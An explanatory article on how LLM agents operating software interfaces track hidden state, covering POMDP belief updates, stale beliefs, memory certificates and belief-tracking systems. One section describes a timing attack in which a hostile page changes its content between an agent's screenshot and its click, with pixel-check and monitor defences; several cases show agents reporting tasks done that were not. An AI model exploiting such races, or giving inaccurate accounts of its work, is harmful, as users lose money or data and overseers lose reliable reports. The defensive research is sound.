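# How LLM agents check their beliefs about hidden state while operating software interfaces

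## What can an agent working through a screen not see?

A GUI agent is a large language model (LLM) that operates software through its graphical user interface, by clicking, typing and scrolling. People use these agents on phones, in web browsers and on desktop computers for chores such as tidying a calendar, filling in a form or moving files between folders. The model has no direct access to the machine's memory. It receives a picture of the screen, sometimes with a text description, and has to infer the rest, such as whether the file it moved has arrived, what the clipboard holds, or whether a form in another tab is still open. The agent bases its next action on its working assumptions about such things, which researchers call its beliefs without implying that it has an inner life.

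### Observe, decide, act, observe again

All GUI agents run some version of this loop. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for letting Claude models control a desktop, describes one. A developer sends Claude a task, and Claude replies with a request for an action, such as a left click at certain screen coordinates. A separate program, which the developer runs, performs the action and sends back the result. The cycle repeats until Claude stops requesting actions or reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

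Claude can also request several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and then a screenshot. Only the screenshot has to come back as an image. The click and the typing can each return a short "OK", which means that the program performed the action. Claude has to learn from the next screenshot whether the application did anything in response.

An agent's observation is what it receives at one step, and it usually takes one of two forms. A screenshot is an image of the display. A structure is a text description that the platform supplies. In a browser, this is the document object model (DOM), the tree of elements that make up the page. Elsewhere it is often an accessibility tree, the inventory of buttons, fields and labels that an operating system provides for screen readers. A structure can give the exact wording of a label that is too small to read in the image, but its quality varies.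 *AgentProg* (Tian, Wen and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a phone agent for long tasks, notes that browsers often give access to a complete DOM, while many phone apps offer an accessibility tree that is incomplete or misleading, or none. Phones also show less at a time because their screens are small.

### What stays out of view

Hidden state is everything about the software or the device that affects what happens next but is absent from the current observation. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists application memory, parts of the DOM and the operating system, and the state of the network, files and databases. The table gives an everyday example of each of six kinds.

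| Kind of hidden state | What the current screen leaves open | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Clipboard | Which of two lines the agent copied before it opened a blank note | Paste inserts one line or the other |
| Navigation history | Whether the agent opened a photo from the gallery or from the file manager | Back leads to the album or to the folder |
| Off-screen selection | Whether three emails further up the list still have a tick | Delete removes them too, or spares them |
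| Files | Whether an earlier move went through or ended in a cancellation | A search of the destination folder finds the file or finds nothing |
| Server records | Whether the shop's server registered an order before the page froze | Pressing "Place order" again may buy the goods twice |
| Timers | Whether a countdown is running or on pause | After the same wait, the alarm goes off or stays silent |

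The selection and server rows are illustrations. The other four come from real Android applications tested in *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026). Liu, Jin and colleagues reached the same screen through two different histories, took the same next action each time, and got different results, a situation known as state aliasing. They built 800 such pairs of histories from 25 templates, covering files, the clipboard, timers and the order of songs in playlists and queues. Ten further cases covered navigation, permissions and settings. Flaky software could have produced the same pattern, so they replayed one pair from each template three times per history. All 150 runs gave the expected result.

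Some of these cases would also mislead a careless person. If the agent copies a sentence and then edits the original, the clipboard still holds the old wording. Two playlists can have the same first eight songs and differ only in the last two, which are below the edge of the screen. A Record button looks the same whether or not the app has permission to use the microphone, but without permission, tapping it brings up a permission prompt instead of starting the recording.

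### Belief as a probability

The standard way to write down this predicament is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Its usual source in artificial intelligence is Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, who credit the underlying theory to earlier work in operations research. Their running example was a robot lost in an office building, but the parts carry over to a phone:

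- a set of states S, where one state s is a full description of the device, hidden facts included;
- a set of actions A, such as taps and keystrokes;
- a set of observations, such as the possible screenshots;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a taken in state s leads to state s′;
- an observation function O(o | s′, a), the probability that the agent then receives observation o.

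A reward function completes the definition by scoring how well things go. It plays no part in working out what is true.

Because the agent never sees s itself, it keeps a belief state b, a probability distribution over the states, in which b(s) is the probability it gives to s. It could simply remember the most likely state. Kaelbling and colleagues argue that this is too little in general, since an agent also needs to know how unsure it is: a robot that is lost should stop and read a sign. After each action and observation, the agent replaces b with a new belief b′:

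b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum runs over all states s in which the agent might have been, and gives the predicted probability that the device is now in s′, based on the old belief and the action. The factor O(o | s′, a) then corrects this prediction according to how likely the agent's observation o would be if the device were in s′. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the agent divides each result by the total of all the results to get probabilities that add up to one.

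Kaelbling and colleagues show that a robot can narrow down its position by remembering its moves and noticing what it fails to see. Their example is a corridor of four squares, numbered from west to east, in which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. The robot starts in one of those three, with equal probability. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west. A move into the wall at either end leaves it where it is. If it doesn't see the goal after the first move, its belief in the first, second and fourth squares becomes 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If it still doesn't see the goal after a second attempt to move east, the probabilities become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74.

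The same arithmetic works for a Save button, here with invented numbers. An agent edits a file and taps Save. The tap works with probability 0.9, so the prediction step gives a belief of 0.9 that the save succeeded. A "Saved" message then appears with probability 0.95 if the save succeeded and 0.2 if it failed, perhaps because the app shows the message before it has finished writing the file.

If the message appears, the weight for success is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 and the weight for failure is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the agent's belief that the save succeeded rises from 0.9 to 0.855 / 0.875, or about 0.98. If no message appears, the weights are 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 for success and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for failure, so the belief falls to 0.045 / 0.125 = 0.36, and the agent should conclude that the save probably failed. The agent therefore learns far more from a missing message than from the one it expected.

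In a third case, which may be common in practice, the agent looks at a screen that is equally likely whether the document is saved or unsaved, such as the document's text. The two observation factors cancel, so the belief stays at 0.9 no matter how many times the agent looks at that screen.

### History in place of belief

Few GUI agents maintain explicit beliefs about hidden state. *HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of errors in which GUI agents misperceive or misreason, observes that modern agents instead work directly from the history of past screens and actions. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), which covers planning by LLM agents more generally, likewise describes a model that runs repeatedly over a growing text log of its actions and observations.

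In principle, an agent loses nothing by relying on its full history instead of a belief state, because it can compute the belief from that history. Hu and colleagues therefore treat a policy that reads the history and one that reads a belief state as equivalent. But this assumes that the history is complete and that the agent draws all the right conclusions from it.

Agents often don't see their full history, because long histories take a lot of computation to process. In the setup of *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026), the agent sees the current screenshot and at most the three most recent pairs of screenshot and action, plus some steps retrieved from earlier tasks. If it copied a phone number five steps ago, it no longer sees the record of that step, although the number is still on the clipboard. Other agents condense old steps into summaries, but Tian and colleagues point out that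 this can also lose details that matter later.

*Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) assumes that an LLM doesn't update its beliefs exactly as the formula above prescribes, but in a learned way that can drift from the correct beliefs. Results from Liu and colleagues suggest how large the errors can be. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, the complete history of each test case and asked it for the current hidden state. It got the clipboard exactly right in 42.5% of cases, the order of a playlist or queue in 38.5%, the location of a file in 17.5%, and the state of a timer in none. An even smaller model that they had trained for this task scored between 87% and 90% on each of the four. The history therefore contained the evidence, but Qwen often failed to use it. These results don't show how well a frontier model would do, though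 it should do better than Qwen did.

*Belief-State Engine* takes such failures as a sign that agents lack a "sufficient statistic" of their history, meaning a summary that keeps everything the history can tell them about the present. A POMDP belief state is one such summary. This seems to be the right description of what is missing, but it leaves open whether agents need actual probabilities or could manage with a well-kept list of notes.

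### Where belief and reality part

Liu and colleagues recorded an agent whose task was to delete a file named q2a8_banana.mp3. It selected q2a8_fancy_banana.mp3 by mistake, confirmed the deletion, and later declared the task complete, although the requested file was still in its folder. This is a belief-reality gap, a conflict between what the agent believes about its environment and what is true.

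Measuring the gap between an agent's beliefs and the actual state of the world takes two accounts of that state. *World Model Science* (2026) infers one from the agent's interaction history, as the state that its actions imply, and builds the other from records such as simulator states, databases and audit logs. It uses the term "local-global gap" for cases where an action is valid at its own step but the agent's overall picture is inaccurate. Such cases are part of why the problem is hard to spot from outside. For example, if an agent wrongly believes it has deleted a file, declaring the task complete is a valid step given that belief.

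The gap can open in four ways.

- The agent misreads the screen: among the failures that Jin and colleagues catalogued are agents that misjudged the general status of a screen, saw buttons that did not exist, or got an element's function or position wrong.
- It assumes that an action worked, a habit that Anthropic acknowledges in Claude and tries to counter by advising developers to ask for a screenshot and an explicit verdict after each step.
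- Something changes after the agent's last look, as when a countdown runs out or a website ends the session, and a belief that was true when the agent formed it has gone stale.
- The agent draws a wrong conclusion about something it cannot see, like the one in a test by Tian and colleagues that had to delete the events on "this Saturday", got the phone's date wrong, and deleted the Saturday events of other weeks too.

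Better note-taking does not cure the last of these, because an agent can hold all the relevant facts and still believe something false. In one of Liu and colleagues' cases, an agent cancelled the copying of one file and completed the copying of another, and its memory recorded both outcomes correctly. When a model then had to say where the first file was, it wrongly answered that the file was missing from the source folder and present at the destination. In 51 histories, the same memory system had explicitly kept both files, their locations and what happened to each, yet the model still derived the wrong state in 42. These histories were designed to confuse, with a decoy file in every one, and the model was again the small Qwen, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use.

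Some of the gap would remain even if the agent reasoned perfectly from what it sees. Jin and colleagues judge an agent against the best that anyone could do with the same information, which they approximate with human experts who see only what the agent sees. By that standard, the agent in the Save example that sees the message and assigns a probability of 0.98 has made no error, even in the roughly one case in fifty where the file is not on the disk. To detect those cases, it would have to open the folder, because reading the same screen more carefully would not help.

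## How does a true belief become false before the agent uses it?

An agent can draw a correct conclusion from a screen and still act on a false belief, because the software keeps changing after the agent looks at it. How quickly a belief becomes false depends on what it is about. A button's position may stay the same for only a few seconds, while a note about the user's habits may stay accurate for months. Some facts change in a database that the agent isn't looking at, and no screen or message shows the change.

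### Seconds: the screen changes while the model thinks

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured the delay between an agent's screenshot and its next action, during which the screen can change. Claude Opus 4.6, running on an Ubuntu Linux virtual machine, did ten tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work in real applications. The delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. This is only a rough figure because it comes from one model and ten tasks, and a faster model would shorten the delay. But no agent that looks, thinks and then clicks can eliminate it, because the model's own computation takes up much of that time.

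Ordinary web pages change a good deal between the agent's observation and its action. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a news site where an advert loads late and covers the spot the agent is about to click. A price can also change after the agent has compared it with the user's budget, or a one-time code can expire before the agent types it in.

Not every change matters. Jiang and colleagues write Bind(a, s) for the element or value that an action a refers to when the page is in state s. If the page was in state s_c when the agent checked it and is in state s_u when the action arrives, the action goes wrong when

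Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

An advert that slides over the target changes both the state and the binding, while a clock updating in the corner of the screen changes only the state.

Programmers call this problem a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race. In the classic case, a program with special privileges checks that it may safely open a file and then opens it by name, but between the two steps an attacker makes the name point to a different file. Operating systems now offer operations that check and open a file in one step, which removes the gap. Jiang and colleagues point out that web pages have no equivalent. Browsers treat an agent's clicks like any others and have no standard way to freeze a page while a model computes its next action.

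The wrong thing will only sometimes appear under a click by accident, but an attacker who controls the page, or who has a program running on the same desktop, can time the change to fall between the agent's look at the screen and its click. This makes the delay a security vulnerability. It is hard to fix because the model sees a genuine screen and reasons correctly about it, so there are no malicious instructions for a filter to detect. In some of Xu's trials, the agent reported that it had clicked the button it intended, although something else had received the click.

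### A check just before the action

Xu's defence is to look again immediately before each click. A small program takes a fresh screenshot and compares it with the one that the model reasoned about. It cancels the click if any of three tests fails:

- The patch of 160 by 160 pixels around the click must look nearly the same as before, with a score of at least 0.92 on a similarity measure that gives identical images a 1.
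- Across the rest of the screen, no more than 0.2% of the pixels may have changed noticeably.
- No new window may have a title that contains a word such as "alert" or "warning".

With Claude as the agent, this check stopped all 180 trials in which an attack changed something visible. It stopped only one trial in 45 when the attack changed how a web page worked but not how it looked, and that was because an unrelated animation triggered it. The check added less than a tenth of a second per action. Asking a model to look again would have added about five seconds, nearly doubling the delay that caused the problem.

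The perfect score on visible attacks may overstate how well the check detects them, since Xu chose the thresholds after measuring how strongly attacks of these kinds changed the screen. The check raised no false alarms in 30 trials without an attack, but that is too few trials to establish that false alarms are rare. A check that wrongly cancels one action in ten would still have about a 4% chance of raising none.

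*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) later tested the check on busier screens. On 100 OSWorld tasks, run three times each, the agent succeeded in 67.3% of runs with the check and 66.3% without it, which is no real difference. On 49 web tasks whose pages change by themselves, such as live dashboards and games, success was 33.3% with the check and 39.5% without. Su and colleagues explain that comparing pixels cannot separate a harmless refresh from a change that makes the click wrong. In Jiang and colleagues' terms, the check detects a change of state, but the agent needs to know whether the binding has changed.

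That explanation is convincing because the losses occurred mostly with dashboards and short-lived notifications. The size of the loss is less certain. Su and colleagues re-implemented the plain agent's fixed waiting time in their own controller, and a separate run of that version also scored 33.3%.

NightWatch is a small model that follows the screen while the main model thinks. It answers fixed questions, such as whether a dialog has appeared or whether the target of the next click is still in place. Simple thresholds on its answers determine whether the system interrupts the main model, cancels its pending action or takes the next screenshot early. In one colour-matching game, the swatches rotated during the 5.8 seconds the agent took to produce a click on the cyan one. NightWatch cancelled the click, which would have landed on orange.

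With NightWatch, the same agent solved 44.2% of the web tasks. When NightWatch could not cancel actions, the share of clicks whose target had changed rose from 3.6% to 15.9%. On OSWorld, NightWatch cut the share of steps with a stale action from 17.4% to 8.3%, but the success rate rose only from 66.3% to 68.0%. This suggests that most stale actions do no lasting harm on a desktop that changes fairly little on its own.

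No check can entirely remove the delay between checking and acting. Jiang and colleagues propose a check for browsers that records changes to the page's structure and layout while the model plans, then inspects the record just before the action. They estimate that this shortens the period in which a change can go unnoticed from seconds to the order of a hundred milliseconds.

### What to do when the check fails

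After a failed check, the agent can show the model the new screen and let it decide again, but the screen may change again while the model is deciding. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, tested how much this matters with a balloon that drifts across the screen while Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, works out where to click. They compared three responses: keeping the original click, running the model again on a newer screenshot, and moving the pending click to the balloon's latest position without another model call.

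When the balloon moved at 1 pixel per second, keeping the original click, running the model again and moving the pending click all succeeded in all 100 trials. At 2 pixels per second, keeping the original click succeeded every time, but running the model again failed every time. The balloon was large enough for the original click to land, but it had moved away by the time the second model call finished. At 4 pixels per second, both failed every time, while moving the pending click always worked. Apart from the slowest balloon, running the model again did well only when the screen changed once and then stayed still. It succeeded in 99 trials when the balloon made a single jump, and in 98 when an authenticator code changed once before the agent had entered it.

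Moving the click took about a thousandth of a second, while another model call added up to 6.1 seconds. But Chen and Wang had to write a separate update rule for each task, and such a rule only works while the intended action stays the same. In another of their tasks, a trading signal reversed, which changed the right action, so the model had to decide again. Looking again is probably good enough for most real software, which changes and then settles. On a screen that keeps changing quickly, the agent needs either a faster model or a way to correct the details of an action at the last moment.

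### Days or sessions: old notes and new evidence

Some agents carry notes from one session to the next. They have plenty of time to notice that a note is out of date, but they have to connect it with evidence that may not mention it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this problem. In one example, a user says they cycle to work every day, and months later asks how to recover from a broken leg. The user never says they have stopped cycling, but an assistant planning their commute should no longer suggest the bike.

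STALE tests conversational memory. All the evidence is in past chats between a user and an assistant, with no screens, files or applications, so it applies to GUI agents only by analogy. For instance, an agent that has noted where its user files expenses should doubt that note when it learns that the user has a new employer.

The benchmark has 400 scenarios with three questions each, 1,200 in all, buried in chat histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In some scenarios the new evidence concerns the same fact as the old belief, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up the utilities in a Portland flat. In the others it concerns a different fact with consequences for the old one, like the broken leg. The three questions test three abilities:

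- recognising that a belief is out of date, when somebody asks directly whether it still holds;
- rejecting a request that takes the old belief for granted, such as one for a bike maintenance plan;
- acting on the new situation unprompted, for example when the user asks for a commuting plan.

The table averages the scores over both kinds of scenario.

| System | Recognises the outdated belief | Rejects the false assumption | Acts on the new situation | Overall |
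|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

These models date from March 2026 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to today's best models. Gemini usually recognised that a belief was out of date when asked directly, but mostly went along with requests that assumed the belief still held. Its score for recognising outdated beliefs fell from 92% when the new evidence concerned the same fact to 69% when it concerned a different fact that affected the belief indirectly.

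Chao and colleagues looked for the cause in LightMem, an existing memory system. LightMem retrieved the new evidence for about three quarters of the questions that named or assumed the old belief. But when that evidence first came in, LightMem had recalled old entries and marked only 3.3% of them as needing an update. The old and new notes therefore both stayed in memory, and the model had to reconcile them while answering.

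CUPMem, a prototype remedy, updates its stored notes when new evidence arrives. It identifies which facts the evidence changes and which others the change might affect, then asks a language model whether each related note should be kept, removed, replaced with a new value, or marked unknown. It answers later questions only from the notes that remain. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, with large gains in recognising outdated beliefs and rejecting false assumptions. It was still weak at acting on the new situation, where Gemini without CUPMem did much better.

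CUPMem depends on a fixed list of the kinds of fact it tracks, and it cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem. The scores come from scenarios in which the old belief has become false, so they don't measure how often a system would discard a note that was still true.

### Silent change

CUPMem needs new evidence to trigger it. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) examines a case where none arrives. A user asks an assistant to pay back a friend for dinner and gives the friend's phone number. The agent finds the number in the contacts app, identifies the matching account on the payment service Venmo, sends the money and stores the account for next time. Later the number passes to a different contact, but the agent isn't notified. The next request looks just like the first, so the agent recalls the stored account and pays the wrong person.

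Their solution is to store each belief with a "derivation certificate", a record of the facts from which the agent derived it. A certificate is a set of pairs (f₁, v₁), …, (fᵣ, vᵣ). Each f is a query that reads something from the software without changing it, and each v is the answer that the query gave at the time. The belief is fit for use in the current state W of the software only if

fⱼ(W) = vⱼ for every j

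In the payment example, f looks up the phone number in the contacts app, and v holds the ID and email address of the contact it found. The belief then goes through these steps:

1. After the first payment, the agent stores the Venmo account together with the certificate.
2. At the next request, a program checks that the stored account follows from the values in the certificate. This needs no access to any app, and catches notes that somebody has corrupted or planted.
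3. The program looks up the phone number again.
4. If the same contact comes back, the agent uses the stored account. It still has to make the new payment, because the certificate vouches for the recipient and says nothing about whether the user has settled the debt.
5. If a different contact comes back, the agent sets the note aside, works out the recipient from scratch and stores a new certificate.

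Ren and Zhang tested the method in simulated apps, such as ones for music, email, payments and notes. An agent attempted each of 700 tasks six times. After the third attempt, the researchers secretly edited the data so that the right answer or target changed. In a parallel set of runs, they left the data alone. The table covers the last three attempts. Its final column counts actions such as payments to the wrong person, out of 849 attempts at tasks that called for an action.

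| What the agent does with a stored belief | Success, data unchanged | Success after a silent change | Wrong-target actions after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts it | 83.4% | 18.4% | 143 |
| Keeps none and starts from scratch | 72.4% | 68.9% | 1 |
| Retests its certificate first | 80.7% | 70.6% | 1 |

After a silent change, an agent that trusted its memory did far worse than one with no memory. Certificates prevented nearly all of that damage and kept most of the benefit of memory. Compared with starting from scratch, they raised success only slightly but cut the cost per success by about a quarter. The check rejected all 537 certificates that the edits had made false. When Ren and Zhang changed only irrelevant data, it raised no false alarms in 3,271 checks. STALE's scores do not include this kind of test.

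A certificate protects only against changes in the facts it lists. If the question is which song in a library has the most plays, a short certificate lists the songs and records the play counts of the top three. In 18 tasks, Ren and Zhang let an item from further down the ranking overtake the leader, and the short certificates missed every case. Certificates that covered the whole collection caught all 18, but needed about 28 read calls, compared with nine for the short ones.

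Someone also has to write the queries, which Ren and Zhang did by hand for the task families in the table. When a language model wrote them for 87 unfamiliar tasks, the checks rejected 34 of the 37 certificates that had become false. The agent then succeeded in 55.9% of attempts after the change, about the same as its 55.2% without memory, but at a lower cost.

The agents in this experiment called the apps through programming interfaces, where a read-only lookup is quick and has no side effects. A GUI agent would have to leave the payment form, open the contacts app and read the entry, and might lose its place in the form. The simulated data also stayed fixed during each attempt. In real use, the contact could change between the lookup and the payment, which is the check-and-use race again.

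### When should an agent recheck a belief?

Under the simplest rule, the agent stops trusting a belief after a set time. Ren and Zhang compared this rule with others on 49 tasks, each repeated ten times. Relevant changes occurred at irregular moments, with irrelevant ones in between.

| Rule | Success after relevant changes | Model calls per attempt while only irrelevant data changed | Cost per success (arbitrary units) |
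|---|---|---|---|
| Never recheck | 12.0% | 2.97 | 88.2 |
| Start afresh once the belief is two attempts old | 69.6% | 7.05 | 112.9 |
| Start afresh once it is four attempts old | 65.8% | 4.87 | 91.3 |
| Start afresh after a failure | 70.1% | 2.98 | 75.6 |
| Retest the certificate before each use | 89.1% | 0.94 | 58.9 |

A short age limit wastes work when nothing relevant is changing, and it still misses a change that comes just after a renewal. The comparison is a little unfair to age limits, since an old belief could trigger a quick lookup instead of a fresh start. The certificate rule also benefited in this test from a feature that replays earlier actions without calling the model. Still, age is a poor guide to whether most facts still hold. Age limits suit facts with a known lifetime, such as a login session that ends after fifteen minutes or a code that expires after thirty seconds.

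An agent that goes by events rechecks a belief when something happens that could have made it false, such as its own action, a pop-up dialog or a page reload. NightWatch works this way, and its results on changing web pages suggest that the approach helps when someone has sorted the events that matter from those that don't. It misses silent changes, which produce no event. A failed task also counts as an event, but it comes late. In another of Ren and Zhang's comparisons, an agent that discarded its notes only after a failure had by then acted on ten wrong targets and given 49 outdated answers.

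An agent can use the dependencies between its beliefs to decide which ones to doubt. If it has recorded that the draft in a web form is safe only while the login session lasts, then the end of the session casts doubt on the draft as well. Ren and Zhang trace this idea to the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s, programs that stored the reasons for each of their conclusions. With such records, the agent can also identify what it can safely ignore. In one of their simulations, for questions that depended on a ranking, checking everything around a belief raised a false alarm in 41.3% of cases, while checking only the facts behind it did so in 2.7%. But the agent must find that one belief has failed before it can use these records to doubt others.

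The other three rules don't account for the harm a false belief would do, and ordinary success rates can hide it. After the silent change, Ren and Zhang's trusting agent completed 43.3% of the tasks that called for an action, slightly more than the 40.6% completed by the agent with certificates. But the trusting agent also acted on the wrong target 143 times.

Before an action that is hard to undo, such as making a payment, deleting a file or sending a message, the agent should recheck the beliefs behind it, even if they are recent and the screen hasn't changed. It can usually skip the check if the belief only decides where to scroll next, because the next screenshot will reveal any mistake and only one step will be wasted.

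## In what form can an agent keep its beliefs?

An agent can only recheck a belief that it has recorded. The simplest record is a plain note, such as "message sent". *Belief Memory* (2026) points out that agent memories usually store the agent's conclusions but not how sure it was, so a guess later looks the same as an observed fact. Three systems from 2026 record more than plain notes. Agent-BRACE labels each note with a word for how likely it is to be true. Belief-State Engine calculates a numerical probability for every possible state. EvoBelief keeps notes on the current situation separate from rules about how the environment behaves.

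An example shows how these forms differ. An agent taps Send on a message to Dana, and the app returns to the inbox without any confirmation. The message may have been sent, be waiting for a connection, or still be a draft. If the agent wrongly assumes it was sent, Dana never hears from the user. If the agent sends it again to be safe, Dana may get it twice.

### Statements with a degree of certainty

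*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) splits the agent into two language models. A belief model reads the goal, its own previous list of beliefs and the new observation, and writes an updated list. A policy model then uses the goal, the updated list and the same observation to choose the next action. Neither model receives the full history, so their prompts stay about the same length however long the task runs.

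Each entry in the list is a single claim with one of seven labels. The prompt ties every label to a kind of evidence:

- confirmed: the agent observed it this turn;
- almost certain: the agent observed it earlier, and nothing has contradicted it since;
- probable: it follows from the goal or from a strong pattern;
- possible: the context gives some reason to believe it, but the agent has not looked;
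- unlikely: the agent has looked nearby and found no support;
- doubtful: there is evidence against it;
- unknown: there is no evidence.

When an observation bears out a claim, the belief model upgrades it to "confirmed". When an observation contradicts a claim, the belief model has to replace it at once. For the message to Dana, the list might read:

- It is confirmed that the inbox is open.
- It is probable that the message to Dana has gone out.
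- It is unknown whether the Drafts folder holds a copy.

If the agent then finds the message in Drafts, the belief model should mark the draft as confirmed and the sending as doubtful.

The belief model first learned this format from examples that GPT-5.4 mini had written. Singh and colleagues then trained both models together by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. The policy model earned its reward by completing the task. The belief model earned rewards for keeping up with new observations, for claims that matched the game's true state, for using the whole range of labels, and for the eventual success of the task. Another language model judged how well the list kept up, with the score

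new / (new + missing) × (1 − stale / total)

Here "new" is the number of new facts the update caught, "missing" is the number it overlooked, "stale" is the number of old claims it should have dropped but kept, and "total" is the number of claims in the list. An update that catches eight of ten new facts but leaves one stale claim in a list of twenty scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76.

The main tests were text adventure games generated by TextWorld. Training used only quests, in which the agent explores rooms and handles objects. The final test added treasure hunts and cooking, with 200 games of each kind. The table shows average success across the three kinds for two small open models.

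| Version of the agent | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 4.7% | 65.3% |
| Trained to act on the full history | 58.3% | 74.0% |
| PABU, which keeps a compact record of progress without certainty labels | 59.5% | 62.7% |
| Agent-BRACE | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Agent-BRACE with only "confirmed" and "unknown" | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| Agent-BRACE with a fixed belief model, so that only the policy learns | 51.3% | 56.7% |
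| A fixed model that writes free-text summaries | 39.4% | 45.3% |

The larger model gained less from Agent-BRACE, and not in every game. With Agent-BRACE, it won 88.0% of quests, compared with 74.0% for the agent that read the full history, but it won 69.0% of cooking games, compared with 75.5%. On ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, Agent-BRACE scored 30.7%, compared with 27.9%, and took about twice as many steps.

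Agent-BRACE beat free-text summaries by more than 33 points, but much of that gap comes from training, because Agent-BRACE was trained and the summarising model was kept fixed. A fixed model that wrote labelled claims beat the summaries by 11 or 12 points, which is a better estimate of what the format contributes. The finer labels also seem to help, since cutting them from seven to two lowered performance by 4.5 points with the smaller model and 14 with the larger.

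Singh and colleagues also removed the two rewards that depended on the judge, one for keeping beliefs up to date and one for matching the true state. With Qwen3-4B, average success fell by only four points, and success at cooking rose from 69% to 82%. An agent can evidently do well without being rewarded for true beliefs, so a high success rate is weak evidence that its list of beliefs is accurate.

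### A probability for every possible state

In Chattopadhayay and Halder's *Belief-State Engine*, an ordinary program keeps the belief. After each action, it applies the standard POMDP update and passes the resulting probabilities to a language model, which chooses the next action. The language model never receives the log of past actions and observations.

For the message to Dana, the program needs a list of possible states and a set of probabilities. The numbers here are invented.

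| | Sent | Waiting for a connection | Still a draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief just after the tap | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Chance of seeing no confirmation | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Belief after seeing none | 0.75 | 0.175 | 0.075 |
| Chance that the Sent folder does not show the message | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| Belief after looking there and not finding it | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.28 |

The language model would receive only the three current probabilities. After looking in the Sent folder, it should probably check the connection before tapping Send again.

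The design rests on four axioms about the agent's internal state, meaning whatever it carries from one step to the next:

1. The agent can compute its new internal state from the old one, the latest action and the latest observation, without going back to the history.
2. If two histories lead to the same internal state, they must imply the same probabilities for the hidden facts and for what the agent will observe after any action.
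3. The internal state is a probability distribution over the possible states of the environment.
4. The agent's choice of action depends on the internal state and on nothing else.

Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that any record that satisfies the first two axioms contains at least as much information as the POMDP belief, so that belief is the most compact record that satisfies both. The fourth axiom is the reason for hiding the log from the language model. Two logs can justify exactly the same probabilities but differ in wording or order, and a model that reads them may act differently for no good reason. The proofs show that the model's choices will depend on the right information, but not that it will choose well.

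The main experiment uses the Tiger problem, a standard test for planning under uncertainty. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other. The agent gains 10 points for opening the treasure door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's. It can also listen, which loses 1 point and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. After one reading, opening the door more likely to hide the treasure yields 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average, so the agent should listen again. If two readings agree, the probability that they are correct is 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, and opening that door yields about 6.7 points on average. If they disagree, the tiger is again equally likely to be behind either door.

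GPT-4o, a 2024 model, played 40 games in each of three versions. In one version it saw only the latest reading, and in another it kept its own belief in free text. In both, it opened a door immediately in every game and found the treasure in 32 of 40. In the third version, it had the engine's probabilities, listened 1.45 times on average before opening a door, and found the treasure in 38 of 40.

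This result is weaker than it looks. In a separate batch of 25 games, the same engine succeeded in 21, or 84%. Its average score in the main test was 3.1 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −4.4 to 8.2, so its true average may be zero or negative. The comparison with free text is also flawed, because the engine had the 85% accuracy of listening built in, while the prompts for the other two versions never stated it. GPT-4o therefore had no way to work out that listening once was not enough, and the test cannot separate the value of a numerical belief from the value of knowing how reliable the evidence is.

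In two ablations, the researchers disabled one part of the engine at a time, and the results matched the theory's predictions. Without the step that updates the belief based on what the agent hears, the belief stayed at even odds, and in 23 of 25 games the agent was still listening when time ran out. Removing the prediction step changed little, because listening does not move the tiger.

A larger test had six computers, each either vulnerable to attack or not, which gives 64 possible states. The agent could scan a machine, with some error, or attack it. The free-text version had the highest average score, 7.9 points against −2.8 for the engine, though the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. Its beliefs were also closer to the truth. One likely reason is that the engine's model left out a source of evidence, which makes even an exact update wrong. The engine updated only on scans and treated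 the outcome of an attack as noise. But a successful attack proves that the machine was vulnerable, and the language model's prompt listed the machines already broken into.

### Separate records for the situation and the rules

A failed prediction can mean that the agent was wrong about this message, or that it was wrong about what the Send button does. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, keep these two kinds of belief apart. A situation record lists the objects, relations, quantities and progress in the current task, and the system clears it when the task ends. A rule record carries over to later tasks. Each rule has the form

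C ∧ A ⇒ Y

which means that if condition C holds and the agent takes action A, it will observe Y.

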